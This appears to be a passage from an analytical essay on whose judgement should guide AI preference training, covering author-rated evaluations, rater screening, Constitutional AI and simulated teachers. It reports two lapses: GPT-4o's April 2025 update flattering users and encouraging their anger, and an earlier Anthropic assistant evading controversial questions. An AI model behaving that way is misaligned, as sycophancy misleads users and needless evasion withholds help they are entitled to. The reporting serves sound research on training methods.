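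The same author also compared the model with one the team had trained on InstructGPT's original summaries. The model that had learned from comments won 57% of the time, again with a standard error of five points. This comparison is a better test of the method because it isolates what the comments added, but the lead is only 1.4 standard errors and could be chance. In describing the evaluation, Scheurer and colleagues don't mention blinding or say whether this author had also written some of the comments. They called their findings initial and planned a larger evaluation to confirm them.

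A year later, in *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University hid the systems' identities when students judged their own model. The group wanted to give academics a cheap model that could follow instructions. They used text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model, to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, and trained a small open model from Meta on them. The process cost less than $600.

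Alpaca's training used no human ratings. For the evaluation, five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues said they were surprised that the two models performed very similarly, and acknowledged that the evaluation was limited in scale and diversity.

With 179 comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate among these raters could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 58%. The blinding probably worked better than it would have for most pairs of systems, because Alpaca had learned by imitating text-davinci-003. Its answers had a similar style and length, so the students had few clues about which system wrote which. But this resemblance may also have made a near-tie more likely. If two answers look alike and the difference is a factual error that a student doesn't notice, the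 student's choice is close to random. The team found that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 seemed to.

### Authors who left the main comparison to others

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) came out two months after Alpaca, from researchers at Meta and three universities. They set out to show that a strong language model needs only a small number of good examples to become a useful assistant, and trained theirs on 1,000 prompts with responses. Most came from websites, but the researchers wrote 200 themselves and tried to give their answers a consistent tone.

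In the main comparison, crowdworkers saw LIMA's response to each of 300 test prompts beside a response from one of five other systems, and chose the better one or declared a tie. They rated LIMA as good as or better than text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in 43%. The main text doesn't mention whether the crowdworkers knew which systems they were comparing, though as outsiders they had less reason to favour LIMA.

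The crowdworkers' ratings were independent, but Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, drawing on their own interests and those of their friends. To keep the test separate from the training, one group of authors wrote the training prompts and another wrote the test prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged, however, that the groups had been in significant contact beforehand and that this showed in the data. Of the 50 test prompts they examined, 43 had a training example in a related format.

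The authors themselves also chose which saved version of the model to keep, by looking at its responses to 50 other prompts. They graded 50 of the final model's responses, rating half excellent and six as failures. They also graded ten live conversations, added 30 example dialogues to the training data (ten of which they had written), and then graded ten more conversations. The share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. The paper describes no blinding for these grades, and the raters had good reason to hope the added dialogues would help. But failures fell from 15 in 42 responses to 1 in 46, which is hard to explain by generous grading alone.

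LIMA also provides a rare direct comparison between authors and outsiders. On 50 randomly chosen pairs of responses, Zhou and colleagues gave two raters one point if they agreed and half a point if only one of them declared a tie. The averages were:

| Raters compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two crowdworkers | 82% |
| A crowdworker and an author | 81% |
| Two authors | 78% |
| A crowdworker and GPT-4 | 78% |
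| An author and GPT-4 | 79% |

Authors agreed with crowdworkers about as often as crowdworkers agreed with each other. With only 50 pairs, a difference of three or four points means little, but the authors were clearly applying a standard that outsiders shared. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other, which suggested that a language model could take over some of the rating from both groups.

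High agreement doesn't rule out bias, because it doesn't show which way the disagreements went. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two crowdworkers judge 100 pairs and disagree on 18, with each favouring LIMA in nine of them. Their win rates for LIMA are identical. If an author and a crowdworker judge 100 pairs and disagree on 19, and the author favours LIMA in all 19, the author's win rate for LIMA is 19 points higher. The agreement rates would be 82% and 81%, as in the table. Reporting win rates separately for authors and crowdworkers on the same pairs would have shown whether the authors favoured LIMA more often.

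The LIMA results also provide an indirect check on Alpaca. Zhou and colleagues trained a model about nine times as large as the original Alpaca on the same 52,000 examples. The crowdworkers preferred LIMA to this larger Alpaca by a wider margin than they preferred it to text-davinci-003, so they seem to have thought less of the larger Alpaca than of text-davinci-003. The Stanford students had rated even the smaller Alpaca level with text-davinci-003. The students may have been too generous, but the prompts were also different. Alpaca's came from an existing test set with tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, and a model could do well on those but worse on the questions that Zhou and colleagues wrote.

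### Databricks' employees as writers

Companies can draw on far more people than research groups can. In spring 2023, the software company Databricks asked its roughly 5,000 employees to write training data for Dolly 2.0, a language model that other businesses could use and modify. Earlier open models, including the first Dolly, were trained on ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI's terms prohibited using to build competing products. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), management made the work a kind of game in which employees submitted examples and improved their colleagues'. They produced about 15,000 pairs of prompts and responses.

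Databricks' employees wrote demonstrations for the model to imitate rather than preference labels, so blinding doesn't apply. The dataset's description, quoted by Search Engine Journal, lists eight task categories, seven of them from the InstructGPT paper. Employees could write about whatever they liked within those categories, but they had to avoid copying from the web, except from Wikipedia in some cases. The model therefore learned what Databricks' staff thought worth asking and how they thought an assistant should reply.

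Dolly's contributors were very different from PEBBLE's three authors. If all 5,000 employees took part, each wrote three examples on average, and most probably had nothing else to do with the model. The large number of contributors limits the effect of any one person's habits.

Collecting data from many employees does less to offset habits that the whole workforce shares. Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, told Tech Brew that the employees came from 40 countries and many different jobs, but that they were mostly men at a technology company, with very few doctors or musicians. He argued that the data could still suit the company's intended business uses, and hoped that others would add to it. That defence is reasonable for a model that summarises company documents, but would be much weaker for one that answers medical questions from the public.

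### OpenAI's testers and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and had to choose between its staff's impressions of the new model and its users' ratings. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear, for example by praising a bad plan or encouraging someone's anger.

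For the update, OpenAI made changes to the model's training, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that the changes together had probably weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the user ratings may have made the problem worse. OpenAI did not say whose judgements the main signal was based on, so we can't tell from this case whether training on staff ratings would have worked better.

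Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the new version to a small number of users, then looked at their clicks, their choices between pairs of responses and how much they used it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". They were supposed to judge whether the model was helpful and respectful and followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behaviour. They knew they were talking to a new version.

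The automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh a vague concern from a few employees against favourable numbers. It gave more weight to the numbers and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

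By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The company described the release as "the wrong call" and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, also thought the biggest mistake was following the automated tests and user trials instead of the testers.

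OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly reported it during the hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. They noticed a change for the worse that did not show up in the user data, but they did not identify what it was or foresee how serious it would become.

OpenAI's testers may have noticed a problem with GPT‑4o because they were doing a different job from the users. A user who clicks thumbs-up is reacting to one answer, often about their own life, and flattery can be pleasant, while a tester compares many answers on many subjects with earlier versions and written guidelines. This explanation fits OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over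 time.

The case is good evidence that users' ratings can miss a serious fault and that experienced staff can sometimes sense it, but weak evidence of how reliably they do so. OpenAI published this account because the release went badly. If testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, the public would probably never have heard about it. The company also didn't disclose how many testers took part, how many had concerns or how many users tried the update.

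In response, OpenAI said that concerns from hands-on testing could now block a release even when the user data looked good, and that it would sometimes let volunteer users try an update and comment on it before launch.

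## The case that developers' own judgement is the right target

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI let testers block releases, but users' ratings could still count. Some developers go further and treat their own judgement as the standard that every rater should meet. On this view, a hired rater who prefers a different answer from the developers has made a mistake.

Someone has to decide what an AI system should do. A chatbot asked about mixing medicines can answer in full, answer with a warning or refuse. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove that choice, because somebody still has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and what to do when they disagree. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write in *Constitutional AI* that the developers of a general AI system "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles to govern it", even if those principles stay hidden.

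Developers are also held responsible for what their system does. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, users will blame the company that released it, and few will think of the contractor who compared its answers. It seems reasonable for the people who will take the blame to decide which answers are better.

Developers can't judge every case themselves, though. Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 human comparisons to train a summariser. At two minutes each, one researcher would need 2,000 hours to make them, or about a year of full-time work. Hired raters solve this problem the way teaching assistants do for a professor with 600 exams to mark. The professor writes a marking scheme and the assistants apply it. If an assistant gives full marks to an answer the professor considers wrong, the professor changes the mark.

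### What a rater's choice is for

Coyne calls this the extension model, because raters extend the developers' judgement to cases that the developers have no time to judge, and compares it with two other accounts of what raters contribute. The difference is clearest when raters and developers disagree, such as when a rater marks a chatbot's joke as offensive and the developers find it harmless.

Under the extension model, the developers can overrule a rater they disagree with, because the rater's job was to predict what the developers would say. Under the evidence model, the rater's label gives the developers a reason to doubt their own view, since the rater may know something they don't. That could be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.

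Under the authority model, the raters' verdict gives the developers a reason to act even if it doesn't change their minds, much as a vote in parliament binds a minister who argued against it. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers have agreed to give it that authority. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature."

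Each model calls for a different way of choosing and checking raters:

| Model | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the raters | How to combine their labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to choose as the developers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Developers' reference labels, or agreement among raters | One verdict per item is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | One verdict per item is usually enough |
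| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither reference labels nor agreement | Keep the share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither reference labels nor agreement | Use a fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

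If seven of ten raters find a joke harmless and three find it offensive, a team using the extension model can record it as harmless and treat the three dissenting ratings as noise. A team studying a community's views would report the 70/30 split as its finding. A team that gives raters authority might follow the majority, but it would also have to ask whether the three raters belong to a group the joke insults and whether their votes should count for more.

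Coyne offers two arguments for the extension model. The first is that companies own their systems, and what a chatbot says affects their reputation and perhaps their interest in free speech. Coyne thinks this supports the extension model fairly strongly for style and helpfulness, and to some extent elsewhere. The second is that the extension model makes developers clearly accountable for harmful answers, because it leaves all the responsibility with them. The evidence and authority models spread some of that responsibility by giving developers grounds for leaving raters' judgements alone.

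The ownership argument is convincing for questions like whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, just as a newspaper can set its house style without giving readers a vote. But owning a chatbot doesn't make its owner right about medicine. Coyne accepts this and mainly proposes that developers split rating into separate tasks and choose a model for each. Coyne recommends expert evidence for questions such as drug doses, evidence about community standards for offensiveness, and the authority model for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election.

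Accountability is a good reason for developers to keep a veto, but it doesn't show that raters should imitate developers' tastes. An airline is responsible for the safety of its aircraft, but its executives' opinions don't determine which repairs are adequate. Similarly, developers could adopt the verdicts of a representative panel and still be accountable for choosing the panel and releasing the system.

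### Applying a rule or reporting an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction for text labeling outside preference learning. In descriptive labeling, people give their own beliefs, while in prescriptive labeling they apply one belief that the guidelines set out. A researcher studying what different people consider hateful needs descriptive labels, but an engineer enforcing a social media company's content policy needs prescriptive ones.

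Prescriptive labeling is the natural method for developers who accept the extension model. The two ideas differ, though, because the belief written into the guidelines could come from a law or a public assembly instead of the developers.

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another applied detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the guidelines group but was given only a short definition of hate speech.

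| Group | Average agreement between two members | Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines worked very well, but the short definition had no measurable effect. The control group and the personal-feeling group didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, so Röttger and colleagues concluded that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. Developers who ask raters to pick "the more helpful answer", with only a sentence of explanation, may therefore believe they are extending their own judgement when they are collecting the raters' opinions. Röttger and colleagues call this mixture an undesirable middle ground because the labels neither record a range of beliefs usefully nor reflect one belief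 consistently.

The 93.7% shows that people can learn a rule, which the extension model requires, but not that the rule was good. People could agree equally well on a bad rule if someone explained it clearly.

Written guidelines also make developers easier to hold to account, because outsiders can read them and object. But no set of guidelines covers every case, and raters fill the gaps with their own judgement. Readers normally can't tell which labels came from the guidelines and which from the raters' own judgement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record the guideline behind each label, and identifies only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that required them to name it. The paper proposes storing the relevant guidelines with every label, so that a team that found a bad label could see whether to rewrite the guideline or retrain the rater.

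### How OpenAI passed its judgement to hired raters

Three OpenAI papers from 2019 to 2022 show developers trying to apply something like the extension model. Their teams overlapped, and each team learned from the previous one's problems.

Ziegler and colleagues gave Scale AI brief instructions for each task, along with their example comparisons, of which there were about 100. For cheerful text, the instructions were essentially to choose the most positive and happy continuation and to reject anything offensive. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted raters. Those raters labeled many more items, and Scale used the ones that several of them agreed on as test questions. It then mixed the test questions into the work of a larger group of freelancers and removed the freelancers who did badly on them. Sometimes it also checked quality against a small number of the researchers' own labels.

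Most freelancers therefore had to match the trusted raters, who had learned the researchers' standard from a short description and some examples. If the trusted raters misunderstood that standard, their mistake could become the answer freelancers were expected to give. The researchers later concluded that what the raters had evaluated differed from the quality they wanted, most visibly because the raters liked copied sentences.

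The agreement rates point the same way, though the paper contradicts itself about them. The 38% and 46% that its main text gives for researchers and hired raters appear in a more detailed appendix table as the figures for pairs of hired raters. The table is probably the better guide, since it lists every pairing with a margin of error. Its figures appear below beside those from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues:

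| Who compared labels | Ziegler and colleagues: cheerful text | Ziegler and colleagues: Reddit summaries | Stiennon and colleagues: Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% | 73% |
| A researcher and a hired rater | 44% | 38% | 77% |
| Two hired raters | 38% | 46% | 72% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable across the papers because the rate of agreement expected from guessing differs. Within the 2019 summaries, hired raters agreed with one another more often than with the researchers. The margins of error are wide, but this is what one would expect if the raters had settled on their own standard. A team that checked only whether its raters agreed with each other would have missed the problem.

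Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing short summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They explained that they hired raters because they had limited capacity to make the comparisons themselves. They come close to stating the extension model, in which raters extend the researchers' own judgement.

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them and drafted instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. During the main work, raters wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the original post, which helped expose ambiguous wording. They then recorded their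 preference on a nine-point scale. The researchers periodically labeled some of the same items, held office hours and video calls about disagreements, and dismissed the weakest performers.

On one subset of comparisons, the raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are two and four percentage points, respectively, so the gap is smaller than its own uncertainty and doesn't show that the raters understood the researchers better than the researchers understood one another. Across the whole training set, the team's estimate of agreement between researchers and raters was also lower, at 73%. Still, the raters agreed with a typical researcher roughly as often as another researcher would have, which is about as much agreement as could be expected under the extension model.

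When the team took the most common choice of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The improvement suggests that much of the disagreement was random error around a similar standard, because voting would have reinforced a taste that all the raters shared and the researchers didn't.

The figures also raise a problem for the extension model, which assumes that developers have a judgement to extend. Suppose each researcher follows a common standard 84% of the time and otherwise makes independent mistakes. Two of them then agree when both follow it or both depart from it:

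0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73

This matches the observed 73%, so the researchers may well have shared a standard that they applied imperfectly. But lasting differences in taste could also produce the same 73%, and then "the developers' judgement" would depend on which developer made the reference labels. Having the same researchers label the same comparisons again would help separate the two explanations. The 95% agreement on comparisons that the team had discussed suggests that discussion can at least build a common view.

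### InstructGPT and its mixed instructions

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues moved from summaries to almost any request a customer might make, including sensitive ones. They tested how often candidate labellers agreed with the researchers' labels, had the candidates write answers to sensitive prompts, graded those answers from 1 to 7, and asked the candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the answers, and made the final choice subjectively.

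Coyne treats InstructGPT as a leading example of the extension model and quotes the team's statement that it was "aligning to our preferences." In the original paper, that statement is the second of four caveats about whom the model was aligned to. The others are about the hired raters, the customers whose prompts the team used, and the fact that those customers didn't represent everyone the model might affect. The passage shows that the researchers recognised their own influence, but it is weaker evidence that they considered their judgement the right target, especially as they declined to say so. Stiennon and colleagues are a clearer example.

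Coyne also uses InstructGPT to illustrate two ways a rating process can go wrong. The first is self-defeat, where one part of the process undermines another. Coyne's example is that OpenAI selected raters for agreement with its researchers but also for their ability to recognise speech that different groups would find sensitive, an ability that seems to require independent knowledge.

This criticism may be too harsh. Coyne allows an exception when the developers' own preference is to follow some outside standard, and Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. A developer can, without contradiction, want to know what other people find hurtful. The test is still a problem, because the researchers wrote its answer key for sensitive content. A candidate who recognised an insult the researchers had missed would have lost a point.

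The other problem is fragmentation, which occurs when instructions leave raters unsure whose standard to use. OpenAI told raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne argues that a rater could read this as a question about company policy, community standards or personal opinion. The fuller instructions support Coyne. They include specific rules that suit the extension model, such as not giving rambling answers, but for borderline cases OpenAI told raters to consider which answer they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. This makes the rater's own preference the standard in the cases where it is most likely to differ from the developers'.

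### What a screening test changes

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes another kind of screening, in which researchers pick a group of "super raters", for example because their agreement is high. A screening test can change the labels.

Suppose 100 people apply to rate answers for a chatbot. Half of them agree with the researchers on 85% of items and half on 65%, so the average agreement rate is 75%. Each applicant labels 20 items, and the researchers hire everyone who matches them on at least 15.

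| | Higher-agreement applicants | Lower-agreement applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Number who apply | 50 | 50 |
| Agreement with researchers | 85% | 65% |
| Chance of passing | 93% | 25% |
| Expected number hired | about 47 | about 12 |

The chances of passing come from the binomial formula, which adds up the probabilities of 15, 16 and so on up to 20 matches. About 79% of the people hired now come from the higher-agreement group, so expected agreement on future items is

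0.79 × 85% + 0.21 × 65% ≈ 81%

Agreement has risen from 75% to about 81%, though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything. The 12 lower-agreement applicants who passed were lucky to match the researchers on at least 75% of the test, and they will match them on only 65% of later items. With a longer test of 100 items and the same 75% pass mark, only about 2% of the lower group would pass, and expected agreement would rise to nearly 85%.

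Whether this is an improvement depends on why the groups differ, which can't be determined from the agreement score alone. If the lower-agreement applicants misread the questions or click at random, the test has removed careless workers, and people on every side of the debate should welcome that. But if they disagree because they like longer, more detailed answers than the researchers do, the test removes most of the people with that preference. A developer who accepts the extension model would be satisfied with either result, while someone studying what the public wants would consider the second a serious error.

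In practice, screening may also have less effect than the example suggests. If errors are independent, the rise from 75% to 81% should raise agreement between raters from about 63% to 69%. But at OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues found that their screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, less than the 77.3% for a second group who had faced no screening test. The two groups may have labeled different kinds of items, or the unscreened raters might have passed the test anyway. Stiennon and colleagues also found that leaving out the labels of raters with poorer agreement did not make their reward model more accurate.

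The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the raters who had produced the training labels, so the model had not merely learned preferences peculiar to people who resembled the researchers. That comparison was fairly easy, however, because GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all. The result is weak evidence that the two groups would agree on closer choices, such as how much detail an answer should contain.

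### Written principles for AI raters

Screening and training are ways to make one person judge like another. Developers can also write down their principles and have a language model apply them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2022, using about ten principles to train a chatbot to be harmless.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its own answer according to one of the principles and rewrote it, sometimes repeating both steps with a different principle each time. The team trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model produced pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and an AI rater chose the one that better followed a principle. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still labelled answers for helpfulness. The team fitted a reward model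 to both sets of labels and used its scores to train the chatbot.

The project began partly because the developers disagreed with their raters. Anthropic had let the crowdworkers rating an earlier assistant decide for themselves what "harmless" meant. They rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant learned to avoid controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would explain its objections instead.

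This is a good example for supporters of the extension model. Each crowdworker saw one exchange at a time, in which a vague reply looked safe, while the developers could see that such replies made the assistant less useful overall. But Bai and colleagues acknowledged that evasiveness could be a virtue in some contexts, so they were choosing between two reasonable policies as well as correcting a mistake.

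The developers also relied on their own judgement when they tested whether language models could recognise the better answer, using 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked themselves. Crowdworkers judged the finished systems and preferred the new assistant to those trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the team had told them to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless. The result therefore shows that the assistant followed the developers' policy well, but it is weaker evidence of what the crowdworkers would have chosen without that instruction.

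Bai and colleagues argued that written principles are more transparent than human labels. A reader can go through ten principles and object to a specific one, but can't read tens of thousands of labels and summarise what a system learns from them. They admitted that they had chosen their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them in future.

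Coyne sees Constitutional AI as partly an extension of the developers' judgement, because they choose the specific principles. But the model applies those principles using what it learned about words and values from its original training text, which may reflect common usage, independent moral thought or both. The vaguer the principle, the more depends on the model's interpretation. "Avoid harm" gives an AI rater very little information about what its developers want, just as a short definition of hate speech gave human raters very little information in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

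### Who writes the principles

Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, on 21 January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe it as a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. The credits name five people, with Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Claude models therefore helped write the principles that are meant to shape systems like them.

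According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the constitution to create training data and to rank responses, a job human raters do in RLHF. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude also uses the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own answers. An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that models need to understand why the company wants certain behaviour so that they can exercise good judgement in new situations.

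The main weakness of prescriptive guidelines is that their rules don't anticipate every case. Explaining the reasons behind the rules could help an AI rater handle the cases they miss, but it also gives the rater more room to reach a conclusion that the developers would reject. For instance, an explanation of why honesty matters may not settle whether a chatbot should volunteer a painful truth.

People outside Anthropic had some influence on Claude's constitution. The acknowledgements include external reviewers as well as colleagues, and ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that experts in fields including law, psychology and philosophy helped with the text. But commenting on a draft doesn't give someone a vote on it, and the values remain the company's. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution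 in latest article*, describe the 84-page document as an attempt to instil the values that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Anthropic also gives Claude supplementary instructions on sensitive matters such as medical advice and cybersecurity, according to ITPro.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, the guidelines its staff were supposed to apply when testing GPT-4o. OpenAI invited public comments on the first draft in 2024, but it writes the document and decides which suggestions to adopt. In both cases, the developers consult other people but keep the final decision, as they should under the extension model.

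### Deciding for other people

Critics can reply that developers have no right to decide how a system should treat everyone else. Coyne acknowledges that the extension model "risks elitism and paternalism", because it gives power to a small and arbitrary group. An AI company's employees were not elected, and their views on grief, religion or politics may be unusual.

Defenders can answer that every product reflects its makers' choices, and that customers who dislike a chatbot's tone can use another one. This is a fair answer for tone, but it is less convincing when the main companies make similar choices, and it fails for people who never chose the product. A job applicant can't switch to another chatbot if an employer uses one to screen applications. Ouyang and colleagues themselves listed the broader population among those with a stake in how a model behaves.

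A better answer is that developers can want the system to serve other people's preferences instead of their own. A Norwegian team building a chatbot for farmers in Kenya might want it to do whatever the farmers find useful. Coyne's exception covers this case, and the charge of paternalism is then much weaker. But the team would have to change how it chooses raters, because agreement with engineers in Oslo is a poor test of who can judge for Kenyan farmers, and the reference labels should come from the farmers.

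Defenders also point out that developers still influence the result when they hire outside raters, since they choose the raters and write the questions. But they have much less influence when they ask 1,000 users an open question than when they hire only people who give the expected answer. Being unable to avoid all influence is a weak reason for developers to seek as much as possible.

Stiennon and colleagues, who stated the extension model most openly, sensibly didn't recommend it for every task. They thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. But for tasks on which people disagree about the right behaviour, they wrote that researchers' labels were probably not an appropriate gold standard, and that people from the affected groups should help define good behaviour and work as raters. That limit covers the controversial questions that chatbots now answer every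 day.

A separate objection is that developers may present their own choices as the public's, which Coyne calls misattribution and considers particularly serious. A company might claim to have followed independent raters when it had in fact selected, trained and corrected them to match its staff. If the system then caused harm, the company could appear less responsible than it was.

In the screening example, suppose the higher-agreement applicants share the researchers' liking for brief answers and the others prefer long ones. The applicants are evenly split, but after the test about four in five of the people hired prefer brief answers. A company could truthfully report that 80% of its raters favoured brevity, but the figure would mostly reflect the researchers' preference, which they had used to choose the raters. Readers would reasonably mistake it for a fact about people in general.

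The extension model doesn't require anyone to make such a claim. A developer who believes in it can say, "We decided what a good answer was, and our raters applied our decision." Ouyang and colleagues came close to this when they described the people behind InstructGPT's preferences as "mostly our labelers and researchers". They were less careful in their abstract, where they wrote of aligning models "with user intent." The raters were not the users and had to guess from the text of each prompt what the user wanted.

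The accountability argument also depends on honest wording. Outsiders can hold developers responsible for a standard only if they can find out what it was and know that the developers set it. For a system trained on human labels, that means publishing the instructions, the reference labels, the pass mark for raters and the number of applicants who failed.

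## The case that developers' ratings are enough to test a learning method

Many researchers who rate their own systems want to know whether a learning method they have invented works. They don't claim that their preferences should be the standard. If a new algorithm can teach a robot to walk with 100 labels where the old one needed 1,000, it seems to matter little who supplied the labels.

On this view, labels are a tool for testing the learning method. A fair test needs a clear goal, so that researchers can tell whether the system reached it, and labels that follow the goal with few mistakes. A representative sample of the public would add misunderstandings and disagreements, which would make a real difference between two methods harder to see.

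Developers are convenient raters for such a test because they already understand the task and can start at once, without recruiting, paying or instructing anyone else.

Simulated teachers are even more convenient. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor used one to test an addition to four existing algorithms on nine robot tasks, with five training runs for each version. The label budgets in their tables add up to about 420,000 labels. At ten seconds each, a person would have needed almost 1,200 hours to provide them, and few teams could collect that much human feedback. The addition significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 comparisons and never significantly harmed it.

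The basic simulated teacher also gives the same answer every time it sees the same pair, so another team can repeat the experiment exactly. It applies the same rule to rival methods, too. In many of these experiments, two methods can't share one set of human labels, because the robot learns while someone rates it and each label changes which clips come next. An author therefore has to label each method's clips separately, usually knowing which method produced them.

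All this supports the view only if methods that do better with labels from a developer or a program also do better with labels from other people. Scores can fall with other raters, provided the methods keep the same ranking. But suppose (the numbers are invented) that method A scores 90 with clean labels and 60 when a fifth of them are wrong, while method B scores 80 and 75. A developer who labels carefully would recommend A, even to a company whose hired raters make that many mistakes and who would get better results from B. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues argue that existing methods depend too heavily on high-quality feedback from experts, which would make such reversals more likely.

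### A simulated teacher and a crowd

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the usual simulated teacher with a large crowd of people. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. For each task, 50 people judged every pair of clips, and the team used the most common answer. The study involved 2,033 people from 46 countries. The robot received ten rounds of feedback, of 100 labeled pairs each, and then practised without further labels.

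The table shows average scores before and after the last round of feedback. A score of 1 equals the performance of a robot that learned directly from the benchmark's reward function.

| Task | Crowd, before | Simulated teacher, before | Crowd, after | Simulated teacher, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

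Labels from people and from the simulated teacher were almost interchangeable until the last round. After that round, the robots trained on the simulated teacher's labels scored higher, especially at standing. A researcher who had used only the simulated teacher would have expected a robot that stood nearly perfectly, but the one trained on people's labels scored 0.61.

Metcalf and colleagues think people struggled to guide the robots once the clips looked close to the goal. Their data make this uncertain, because the raters agreed much more in the last round than in the first, which the team elsewhere takes as a sign that choosing had become easier. The scoring may also explain part of the gap. The benchmark's reward function both produced the simulated labels and graded the finished robots. If people had a slightly different idea of good standing, a robot that learned that idea would lose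 points.

In the first round, when both sources judged identical clips of mostly random movement, the crowd's labels produced better robots than the simulated teacher's on all three tasks. For walking, the scores after a short period of training were 0.87 with the crowd's labels and 0.69 with the simulated teacher's. The team suggests it helped that the crowd often declared ties, which the simulated teacher never did. The simulated teacher adds up rewards, so it picks a winner between two robots flailing on the floor even when the difference means nothing.

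Another of the team's experiments suggests that a test may not need the cleanest labels available. The team trained some robots on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement among raters, and others on 100 random pairs. The random pairs gave better results for standing (0.66 against 0.55) and walking (0.87 against 0.56), and about the same for running. Pairs that everyone agrees on may be the obvious ones, which teach the robot less.

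Metcalf and colleagues concluded that simulated teachers are suitable for developing methods and testing their parts, but that findings about final performance may not carry over to people. That is reasonable for the learning method they used, but because they tested only one, they couldn't show whether two methods would rank the same with different raters.

### Does the better method stay better?

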